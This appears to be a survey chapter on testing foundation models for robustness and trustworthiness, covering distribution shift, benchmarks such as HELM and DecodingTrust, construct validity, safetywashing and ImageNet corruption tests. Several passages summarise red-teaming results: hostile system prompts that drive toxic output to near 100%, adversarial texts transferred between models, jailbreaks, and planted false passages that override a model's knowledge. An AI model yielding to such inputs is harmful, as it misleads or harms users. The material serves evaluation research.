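# Testing the robustness and trustworthiness of large vision and language models

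## What is being tested, and why older tests stopped being enough

Robustness testing of large vision and language models checks whether a model that does well on familiar inputs still does well on unfamiliar ones, including inputs designed to make it fail. It is part of a wider effort to judge whether people can rely on such models, which also covers truthfulness, fairness, privacy and safety. Testers used to work mostly with models built for a single task, such as translating a sentence or naming the object in a photograph, and they checked each model on examples held back from its training data. Developers now train one model on a large share of the public web and use it for almost anything, so testing on held-back examples covers only a small part of what can go wrong.

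### The systems

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) named these systems "foundation models". They defined a foundation model as any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Most of this training, called pretraining, needs no human labels because training examples can be made from the data itself. For example, a model can be trained to fill in a word hidden from a sentence.

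GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave it tasks by writing them into that text, now called the prompt. In few-shot use, the prompt contains some solved examples, such as English phrases with their French translations, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. Brown and colleagues typically gave between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read at once. One-shot use allows a single example, and zero-shot use only a description of the task. All three leave the parameters unchanged, unlike fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model, which adjusts them through further training on what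 are usually thousands of labelled examples. Zero-shot use is the most convenient setting but sometimes an unfair one. Brown and colleagues point out that even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash might be unsure what to put in it.

CLIP, also from OpenAI, connects images with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text and trained two networks together on these pairs. One network turns an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes N image-text pairs and adjusts the networks to make the vectors of the N true pairs more similar and those of the N² − N false pairings less similar.

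To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes a short text for each candidate label and compares. If *u* is the vector of the image and *v*ₖ the vector of the text for label *k*, the probability of label *k* is

$$p(k \mid \text{image}) = \frac{\exp(s \cos(u, v_k))}{\sum_j \exp(s \cos(u, v_j))}$$

where cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, and *s* is a scale factor learned in training. The most probable label is the answer. The user needs no labelled training images from the dataset in question, and Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot as well, stretching a term that in computer vision usually referred to categories a model had never seen.

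CLIP can only choose among labels that the user supplies. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, so that a user can ask it what a chart shows or whether a scan looks normal. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes the usual construction: a visual encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, often one for each small square patch, a fusion mechanism passes those vectors to a language model, and the language model writes the answer token by token. (Vo's own definition is looser, and would admit models that output only scores, as CLIP does.)

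An agent is a language or vision-language model running in a loop. The surrounding software gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. The model requests a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model makes its next request. An early mistake changes every later input, so a test of an agent has to cover the whole chain of actions.

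### Benchmarks, robustness and trustworthiness

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The commonest score is accuracy, the share of items that the model *f* gets right. For *n* items with inputs *x*ᵢ and correct answers *y*ᵢ,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the traditional routine, as Bommasani and colleagues describe it, developers fit a model to the training part of a dataset and report its accuracy on a test part that they kept back. A leaderboard then ranks models by that figure. The routine has driven fast progress, but because the training part and the test part come from the same collection, the figure estimates only how the model will do on more data of the same kind.

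Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs change in ways that should not change the right answer. Trustworthiness covers the properties a user relies on, including robustness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides largely the same properties into reliability and responsibility. Reliability means that a model does its job accurately and consistently, even under difficult conditions, while responsibility means that its behaviour fits ethical principles and social values such as fairness and privacy.

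A model can be robust without being trustworthy. For example, a chatbot that gives out a private person's home address however the user phrases the request is robust, but nobody should trust it. Robustness also matters for the other properties on the list, because a safety score obtained with one wording of a dangerous request means little if the model complies with another. Robustness is therefore both a property to test in its own right and a condition on every other score testers report.

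### Shifted inputs and hostile inputs

Suppose a shop installs an image classifier to recognise fruit at the till. The developer trained it on sharp daylight photographs, but the shop's cheap camera and dim lamps produce grainy pictures, and the classifier has seen few apples in pictures like these. This difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. Suppose a customer then sticks a label on an apple. Bommasani and colleagues recount a well-known demonstration in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because the word "iPod" was stuck to it. The labelled apple is an adversarial input, meaning one that somebody chose in order to make the model fail. It also exploits a weakness particular to models trained on images and text together, which a classifier trained only on images might not have.

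The same contrast applies to text. A company trains a model to judge whether posts on one platform are friendly or hostile, then runs it on another platform. The posts differ, but a given post probably expresses the same sentiment in both places, which is why *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses such a case to illustrate ordinary shift. A user who rewrites an insult until the model marks it as friendly is producing adversarial inputs. These rewrites are adversarial because the user chose them to fool the model, even though any one of them might have been written innocently.

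Both examples of ordinary shift are cases of covariate shift. Let X be the input and Y the right answer, let P be the distribution of the training data and Q that of the data in use. Covariate shift means that

$$P(X) \neq Q(X) \quad\text{while}\quad P(Y \mid X) = Q(Y \mid X).$$

In some shifts, the mix of inputs changes but the rule that links an input to its answer stays the same. In concept shift, that rule, P(Y | X), changes. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which team Lionel Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may well favour Paris Saint-Germain, although the answer has since become Inter Miami. In label shift, the answers become more or less common while the inputs that go with each answer look the same, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms stay the same.

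These distinctions determine whether a tester can reuse the original labels. Under covariate shift the labels remain correct, so a tester can blur a set of photographs without relabeling them. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, the most common mistake is naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable really is. If the blur is so heavy that no person could read the road sign in a picture, nobody could reasonably be expected to give the original label, and a low score reflects the damage to the picture more than any weakness of the model.

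The same textbook writes the cost of a shift as an extra term. With R for risk, the average loss of a model on a distribution,

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P \to Q}(f).$$

Accuracy on a held-out test set measures only R_P. The extra term can be large even when R_P is tiny, for instance because the model has learned a shortcut. A classifier that has seen cows mainly on grass may use the grass to recognise the cow, and a test set that also shows cows mainly on grass will not reveal this.

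An attack calls for a different quantity. Where shift concerns the average loss over Q, an attacker looks for the worst input within reach:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\max_{x' \in A(X)} \ell(f(x'), Y)\right]$$

Here ℓ is the loss on one item and A(X) is the set of altered versions of X the attacker can produce, such as all images within a small distance of the original. One bad version in a million barely changes the average loss, but it is enough to determine the maximum.

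Some papers count adversarial attacks as a kind of distribution shift. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) lists adversarial inputs among the distribution shifts, alongside corrupted and naturally different inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) treats jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its safety training, as out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that do not resemble the training data. The formal definition permits this, since an attack changes the mix of inputs and can leave the correct answers unchanged. In practice, attacks and other shifts need separate tests. A tester can build a shifted dataset once and run every model on it, whereas an attack usually involves a search for inputs that make a particular model fail. If the search finds none, that may only mean it was too short.

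### What training on the web changed

All the definitions above assume a training distribution P that the tester can compare with other data. A foundation model may have several training distributions, and outsiders often see them only in part. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) describes training in stages: pretraining on broad data, training on instructions with model answers, training on human preferences, and sometimes fine-tuning for a particular use. An input can be common in the data for one stage but rare or absent in the data for another. For example, a garbled error message might be common on the web but absent from the polite conversations used in a later stage.

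When a model's training data contain nearly everything, testers have the opposite problem of finding anything unfamiliar to it. *At the Edge of Understanding* avoids this by training a small character-level language model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typos. It then adds one typo per word to a chosen share of the words. Typos are new to this model, and the share of misspelt words determines how far the test text shifts from the training data. A model trained on the web has already seen many typos, so the same edit would be a much milder test for it. Web training data may also contain the test items themselves, a problem known as contamination.

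One model now serves thousands of tasks. This makes each test more important, because every product built on a foundation model can inherit its defects, as Bommasani and colleagues stress. It also makes it harder to say what a test measures. Averaging a model's scores after adapting it to many tasks mixes the quality of the model with the quality of the adaptation, and Bommasani and colleagues want testers to measure some properties of the model directly as well. Familiar datasets also don't always represent a task that anyone needs done. Radford and colleagues note that a dataset of house numbers from Google Street View clearly tests the transcription of street numbers, but that it is unclear what real task CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny photographs, is meant to measure. They argue that a zero-shot score on datasets like CIFAR-10 reflects robustness to distribution shift more than the ability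 to take on a new task.

The wide range of uses also means that no list of tests can be complete. In theory, a test would measure the worst risk across all the environments in which people might use the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a family of environments that is too large includes some where the right answers are arbitrary, so no model could satisfy them all, while one that is too narrow may leave out the shift that matters. Evaluators therefore have to choose the family, by hospital, country, period or type of user, and the result holds only for that choice.

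The prompt is now part of what is being tested. Radford and colleagues found that a class name on its own can be ambiguous to CLIP. "Crane" meant both a bird and a machine in the same dataset, and "boxer" was a dog breed in a set of pet photographs, but a text encoder may well associate it with an athlete. Their default remedy was to put each label in the sentence "A photo of a {label}.", which is also closer than a single word to the full sentences in CLIP's training data. A score therefore describes a model together with its harness, the software, prompts and settings used to test it. Two laboratories can report different scores for the same model without either having made an error.

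Free-text answers are harder to score than labels, which can be checked against a key. A trivia question usually has one right answer, but a request for a joke or for advice on a difficult letter has many good ones, as Yang and colleagues note in discussing how to measure a model's uncertainty. A person or program has to judge each reply. Robustness is also harder to define, because a different but equally good answer to a reworded question should not count as a failure. Telling such an answer from a failure requires judging its meaning, which simple string comparison cannot do.

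Finally, many models can be reached only through a paid interface. The tester sends a prompt and gets an answer, usually without access to the parameters or the training data, and often without the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Testers can still use prompting, but not attacks and diagnostic methods that need the model's internal gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the parameters would change the output. Cost matters too. Yang and colleagues report that some methods of estimating uncertainty, which generate several answers to the same question, cost 2 to 20 times as much as asking once.

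### The order of the work

Because the model has no single task, the tester must first decide which uses and harms matter and define something to count for each. The tester then builds shifted tests by collecting or making inputs that differ from the usual ones in a known way, checks that the answer key still holds, and compares the results with the model's ordinary accuracy. The measure known as effective robustness makes this comparison precise. Attacks come next because they need this baseline. A wrong answer is evidence that an attack worked only if the model answered the same item correctly without it.

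Before comparing models, the tester has to resolve scoring problems such as unreliable graders and answers that vary from one run to the next. The benchmark then needs maintenance, because published test items leak into training data, answer keys contain mistakes, and a test that separated last year's models may be too easy for this year's. The tester can then ask how well the results hold for larger models, for fields such as medicine where the inputs look quite different, and for people using the model for their own purposes.

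## Choosing what to measure: turning trustworthiness into scored tests

Research groups divide trustworthiness into scorable properties in different ways, and their choices partly determine which models look trustworthy.

### Four facets of reliability

*Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) splits reliability into four facets: generalizability, social bias, calibration and factuality. It compares GPT-3, mostly in a later version called code-davinci-002, with much smaller models fine-tuned for each task. GPT-3 received only a prompt, usually with a few examples of the task.

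Generalizability means robustness to distribution shift. MRQA tests it with reading-comprehension questions from six new sources. AdvGLUE contains standard language questions altered to fool models, and Contrast Sets contains examples that experts edited slightly to change the right answer. HANS and PAWS test whether a model relies on word overlap to judge meaning. Two sentences that share most of their words usually agree in meaning in ordinary training data, but often do not in these sets. The main comparison is RoBERTa, a language model that Si and colleagues used in two sizes, with 123 million parameters for the first three rows below and 354 million for the last two.

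| Test set | RoBERTa: score (drop from ordinary items) | GPT-3: score (drop) |
|---|---|---|
| MRQA, new sources | 62.1 (19.5) | 77.2 (2.6) |
| AdvGLUE | 51.7 (40.0) | 69.3 (14.9) |
| Contrast Sets, yes/no questions | 71.1 (15.0) | 80.0 (5.5) |
| HANS | 77.1 (12.0) | 75.3 (2.3) |
| PAWS | 39.5 (49.5) | 73.7 (9.8) |

GPT-3 has a smaller drop than RoBERTa in every row, but it still gets fewer answers right on HANS. Its HANS drop is small partly because it started lower, at 77.6 on the ordinary items against RoBERTa's 89.1. A tester who reported only the drop would call GPT-3 more robust on HANS, even though RoBERTa remains the better choice there.

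One of the datasets for social bias was WinoBias, in which the model must work out which person a pronoun refers to. Some sentences fit a gender stereotype about occupations and others contradict it, so an unbiased model should do equally well on both. On the harder sentences, an older supervised system scored 74.9 when the stereotype held and 47.4 when it did not. The size of GPT-3's bias depended heavily on the examples in its prompt. With a balanced set of 16 examples, it scored 89.2 when the stereotype held and 81.1 when it did not. When all 16 examples fitted the stereotype, the scores were 93.4 and 42.4.

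BBQ, a second bias dataset, pairs questions that can't be answered from the text with questions that can. When the prompt contained only examples answered with some version of "cannot be determined", GPT-3 had a bias score of zero. It was right on 99.9% of the unanswerable questions but only 13.2% of the answerable ones, because it had learned from the examples to decline to answer. The bias score alone would not have revealed the low accuracy on answerable questions.

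A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into *B* bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, acc(b) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 had a calibration error of 18.9 points, compared with 29.4 for a supervised system. Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 2 to 64 raised accuracy from 37.0% to 42.8% but worsened calibration, with the error rising from 11.7 to 13.4. The error was highest, at 24.4, with 8 examples.

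The main factuality test is the most debatable of the four. Si and colleagues took questions that GPT-3 could already answer from memory and added a passage in which they had replaced the true answer with a false one. GPT-3 gave the passage's answer 85.4% of the time, against 33% for a supervised model. Si and colleagues counted this as success because it shows that new information can override old. This behaviour is useful when the passage is a correct update but a weakness when someone has planted a false document, and the test would score it as a success in both cases.

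### A grid of uses and measures

That study used separate datasets for each facet, so it could not show how, say, calibration and bias compare on the same task. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) aimed to apply seven metrics to each of 16 scenarios: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Each scenario combines a task, a subject area and a language. They measured 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric. Most of the others made no sense, such as measuring the toxicity of a model's writing in a multiple-choice test, where it writes nothing.

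HELM chose its seven qualities by collecting those that AI conferences list as research topics, then keeping the ones a tester can measure without knowing how a model was built or where it will be used. This excluded privacy, which depends on the training data, and security, which depends on the surrounding system. It also excluded trustworthiness itself, because measuring it requires knowledge of the social setting. A HELM profile therefore leaves out some things a user might need to know.

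The robustness score uses small changes that leave the right answer alone, such as common misspellings or different capitalisation. For each item, HELM takes the worst result across the altered copies. With *T* for the set of changes and *s* for the score of a single answer,

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{t \in T}\, s\bigl(f(t(x_i)),\, y_i\bigr)$$

Suppose a model answers 90% of items correctly under each of three changes. Its robustness, or worst-case score, is the share of items it answers correctly under all three. That score is 90% if the model fails the same items each time, but only about 73% (0.9³) if the failures are independent. The average score is 90% in both cases. Adding more changes can lower the worst-case score but never raise it, so worst-case scores from two benchmarks are comparable only if both used the same set of changes.

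The formula resembles the one for an attacker in the previous section, but HELM tries only a short fixed list of changes. Liang and colleagues left out real attacks because they need many queries tailored to each model. They also left out most distribution shifts, which would have required information about the training data. For two scenarios, they used Contrast Sets to check the opposite, whether the model changes its answer when the right answer changes. Without such a check, a model that ignored most of its input could look very stable.

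Liang and colleagues ran 30 models through the grid. Earlier work had tested the average model on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and they raised this to 96.0%. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated. They attribute this partly to how they defined the terms, since robustness and fairness are both the accuracy that remains after the input is changed. For fairness, the changes include a switch to African American English. One exception to the correlation was a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. It was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% under the robustness changes.

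Other metrics did not always improve together. Models with better fairness scores tended to show more gender bias in the text they wrote. More accurate models were better calibrated on one multiple-choice test of common sense but worse calibrated on another.

### Ordinary inputs and misleading instructions

HELM's changes to the input were mild. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both on standard benchmarks and on inputs designed to mislead them. It covered eight perspectives: toxicity, stereotype bias, adversarial robustness, out-of-distribution robustness, robustness to misleading examples in the prompt, privacy, machine ethics and fairness.

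The adversarial part started from AdvGLUE, which had been optimised against older models such as BERT. To get harder items, Wang and colleagues generated new attacks against three open models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, and tested them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on the original AdvGLUE, but the new texts were much more damaging. One attack method, aimed at Alpaca on a task of spotting duplicate questions, succeeded 89.2% of the time when its texts were given to GPT-4.

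The out-of-distribution tests used inputs rewritten in unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English, and prompts containing examples in other styles or from other subject areas. They also included questions about events after the presumed end of the training data, where a good answer may be "I do not know". GPT-4 gave that answer more often than GPT-3.5 and did better on the rewritten inputs.

The ranking reversed when the misleading part was an instruction in the system prompt. This text, normally written by an application's developer, tells the model how to behave throughout a conversation. Wang and colleagues wrote 33 system prompts for the toxicity tests alone, including role-play and orders to say the opposite of what is meant. The probability of toxic output stayed below 32% for both models with ordinary prompts but rose to almost 100% with hostile ones, under which GPT-4 was the more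 toxic model. GPT-4 also agreed with stereotypes more often when told to be biased against a particular group.

They suggest that GPT-4 may do worse because it follows instructions more precisely, including bad ones. This fits the results, although GPT-3.5 was more easily misled by accidental patterns in the prompt's examples. Both models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. The test design is still useful, because a test with only polite instructions would have ranked GPT-4 above GPT-3.5, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about misuse.

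Models that accept images need further tests. VHELM, a 2024 extension of HELM to vision-language models, scores nine aspects, including visual perception, multilinguality and safety. MultiTrust, from the same year, tests truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. It also checks whether adding an image, even an irrelevant one, changes how a model handles a text task. A text-only benchmark would miss a model that reveals a private detail only when the request includes a photograph.

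### Does the score track the property?

These benchmarks use the same words for different things. "Fairness" in HELM includes accuracy after a change of dialect, while in DecodingTrust it concerns gaps between groups with different rates of the outcome being predicted. Whether either score measures fairness is a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure.

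Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task that represents it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim that people draw from the score. Validity can fail at each step. GSM8K, a popular set of short school mathematics word problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and answers are scored by whether the final number matches. A model can get a problem wrong because it misread the text or made an arithmetic mistake, and it can get one right because it saw the problem in training. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but want more argument before anyone treats it as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

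A review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, conducted with 29 expert reviewers, found that about 78% defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and just over half offered any evidence of their validity. These percentages rest on reviewers' judgements. In a sample of 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

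*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks. In one case, a model detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the positive images contained a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to spot the tube. Its performance dropped by over 20% when researchers removed those images. The score had been measuring how well the model detected patients who had already been treated, which is of little use for diagnosis. The review also cites an analysis which found that four fairness benchmarks, including WinoBias, did not clearly define terms such as "stereotype".

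Testers can check validity with numbers too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates this with mathematics benchmarks. If several of them all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, which is called convergent validity. The scores should also be able to tell mathematical reasoning apart from other abilities, which is discriminant validity. The simplest statistical model for this treats each score as the product of a hidden ability:

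$$s_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_j \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here s_ij is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, μ_j is the benchmark's average, θ_i is the model's hidden ability, λ_j is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and ε_ij is everything else, including noise. If a "safety" benchmark and a general-knowledge benchmark both depend almost entirely on the same θ, the safety scores will correlate with general knowledge, which the safety benchmark was not meant to measure.

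### Separating safety from general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for exactly this problem. Their title is a name for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. They took 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and arranged the results in a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After rescaling every column to mean 0 and variance 1, they found the first principal component, PC₁, the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is its position along that line:

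$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot \text{PC}_1)_i$$

For chat models, this one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues then reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical. They treat anything below 40% as low; the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

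| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, settled questions | Social bias | 76.8% |
| AdvGLUE | Robustness to altered text | 65.5% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting misuse | −31.4% |
| BBQ, open questions | Social bias | −37.3% |
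| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks mostly followed capability. A benchmark's name was a poor guide to whether its scores would do so, as the two halves of BBQ show. Si and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used AdvGLUE as a robustness test, but the unaltered questions behind it correlate with capability at 61.7%, so the alterations did almost nothing to make it a separate measure. Jailbreak scores had a weak negative correlation with capability, in line with the earlier finding that the more capable GPT-4 was easier to misdirect.

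The choice of metric can matter as much as the dataset. Besides calibration error, Si and colleagues reported the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, where lower is better. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it splits into two parts. With *c* for confidence and a(c) for the share of answers at that confidence that are right,

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(a(c) - c)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[a(c)(1 - a(c))\bigr]$$

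The first part of the Brier score measures calibration. The second part shrinks as a(c) approaches 1, so a more accurate model can score better even if it is worse calibrated. For example, a model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that always states 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better (lower) score of about 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for the square root of the first part alone. They recommend using that square root to compare models.

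Eriksson and colleagues, discussing the study the following year, accept that safety and capability may be largely entwined, though their point is that a more capable model can also do more harm. They share the concern that serious bias and safety faults can persist while the scores rise. The high correlations with capability also need careful reading, because the models ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and correlations tend to look stronger across such a wide range than among close competitors. A difference between two leading models' TruthfulQA scores might therefore have little to do with capability.

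What a safety score needs to show depends on its purpose. Someone choosing a model for a help line wants fewer false statements and need not care whether the improvement comes from safety work or from a larger model. A developer who claims safety progress needs to show that the gain exceeds what a larger model would have brought anyway. For that second purpose, Ren and colleagues give sound advice when they recommend that anyone publishing a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. As they note, a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a benchmark full of random noise would have one too.

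### One score or a profile

When models are scored on several measures, people will want to know which is best overall. Liang and colleagues declined to combine their scores into a single number because they think no one way of combining them suits every user. They still consider single numbers useful, as gross domestic product is for economies, because a grid of results can overwhelm the person who has to decide. Others, in work that Eriksson and colleagues review, object that a ranking is easy to act on but reveals little about when and why models fail, which matters more for safety.

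An invented example shows what is at stake. Two models have these scores out of 100:

| Property | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 85 | 70 |
| Fairness | 80 | 75 |
| Privacy | 60 | 85 |

With weights that add up to 1, the overall score is

$$S = w_r \cdot \text{robustness} + w_f \cdot \text{fairness} + w_p \cdot \text{privacy}$$

With equal weights, A scores 75.0 and B scores 76.7, so B wins. A tester who cares most about robustness might choose weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and then A wins by 78.5 to 74.5. A much smaller change is enough to reverse the order: if the weight on fairness stays at one third, A overtakes B once the weight on robustness rises from 0.333 to just above 0.375, and few people could defend one of those weights over the other.

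Even with equal weights, the order of the models depends on how the tester combines the scores. Liang and colleagues rank models within each metric by the share of head-to-head comparisons they win across scenarios. If the tester applies the same rule across these three properties, A comes first with two wins to one, because B's large margin on privacy counts as only one win. B comes first, by 70 to 60, if the tester judges each model by its weakest property.

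Averaging correlated scores implicitly gives extra weight to whatever they share. An average of HELM's accuracy, robustness and fairness scores would largely count the same thing three times, and a "trust score" built from ETHICS, TruthfulQA and AdvGLUE would be close to a capability ranking. A tester who publishes an overall score can reduce this problem by publishing the components and weights alongside it, and by checking whether the models' ranking stays the same under reasonable changes to the weights.

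Some requirements should be set as minimum scores and kept out of the average. If a hospital requires a privacy score of at least 80, it will reject Model A, however robust the model is. If one of the remaining models is at least as good as another on every property and better on some, it ranks higher under any positive weights. Liang and colleagues expect this to be rare when the tests are broad enough, so in most comparisons somebody has to decide which failures matter more.

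## Testing image recognition on shifted data

Image classification is convenient for testing robustness to distribution shift because each picture has one correct label and hundreds of models share the same reference dataset, ImageNet. The 2012 version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and its separate validation set serves as the in-distribution (ID) test. A tester also needs a shifted, out-of-distribution (OOD) set with matching classes, and a way to tell whether a model does better on it than expected from its ID accuracy.

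### Corrupted photographs

Testers create a synthetic shift by altering existing test images by computer. Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced the best-known example, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five strengths. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Testers can compare results across the five strengths to see at what point a model begins to fail.

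The usual summary is the mean corruption error, or mCE. If E_{c,s} is a model's error rate on corruption *c* at strength *s*, then, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) sets it out,

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}$$

AlexNet, an early neural network, is the baseline for mCE. Its own mCE is 1, usually written as 100, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also ties every score to the weaknesses of one old model. For example, if there were only two corruptions, and AlexNet's error were 90% on the first and 60% on the second, a model with errors of 60% and 30% would get an mCE of 58.3, while a model with errors of 45% on both would get 62.5, even though both average 45%. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* sensibly reports the plain average as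 well. It also notes that research groups have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, so two published scores may not be strictly comparable.

An mCE can fall simply because a model is better at everything. The relative mCE corrects for this by counting only the rise in error above the model's error on clean images:

$$\text{relative mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s}\bigl(E_{c,s}-E_{\text{clean}}\bigr)}{\sum_{s}\bigl(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\bigr)}$$

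AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean images, and the later ResNet networks are far more accurate. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the work, found that mCE had improved along with accuracy. Relative mCE, which corrects for clean error, had not improved, so most of the apparent gain in robustness was a gain in accuracy.

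The test is informative only if the corruptions are new to the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on them, ask researchers to state clearly if they have done so, and provide a separate set for development.

### New photographs

A natural shift comes from images that differ because of how people made or collected them. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, use five popular sets:

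| Test set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes |
| ImageNet-R | Art, patterns and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes |
| ObjectNet | Real objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassified |

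Most ImageNet models score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, even though ImageNetV2 was meant to reproduce ImageNet and so should be the easiest of the shifted test sets. People do about equally well on both.

These sets are closer than ImageNet-C to what a model might encounter in use, but they give less control over what changes. ObjectNet varies background, rotation and viewpoint together, so a low score can't be traced to any one of them. ImageNet-A scores need extra care because its images were selected for being misclassified by ResNet-50. That model does badly on the set by construction, and similar models are likely to share some of its errors. A later section discusses whether results on synthetic shifts predict results on natural ones.

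### Matching classes and fitting a baseline

ImageNet-R covers only a fifth of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so comparing accuracy on it with accuracy on all 1,000 would mix the effect of the style with the effect of the classes. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) keeps only the classes that appear in every test set, as is usual.

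Sometimes a test dataset's classes don't match ImageNet's. One video dataset has a class for "person", which ImageNet lacks, so testers have pooled a model's predictions for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. CLIP avoids this problem because the user can type in the dataset's own class names. CLIP's developers found that doing so raised its accuracy on shifted data by about 5 percentage points on average, with most of the gain on a few datasets. Any difference in accuracy between CLIP with custom names and an ImageNet model with pooled classes therefore partly reflects the difference in labels.

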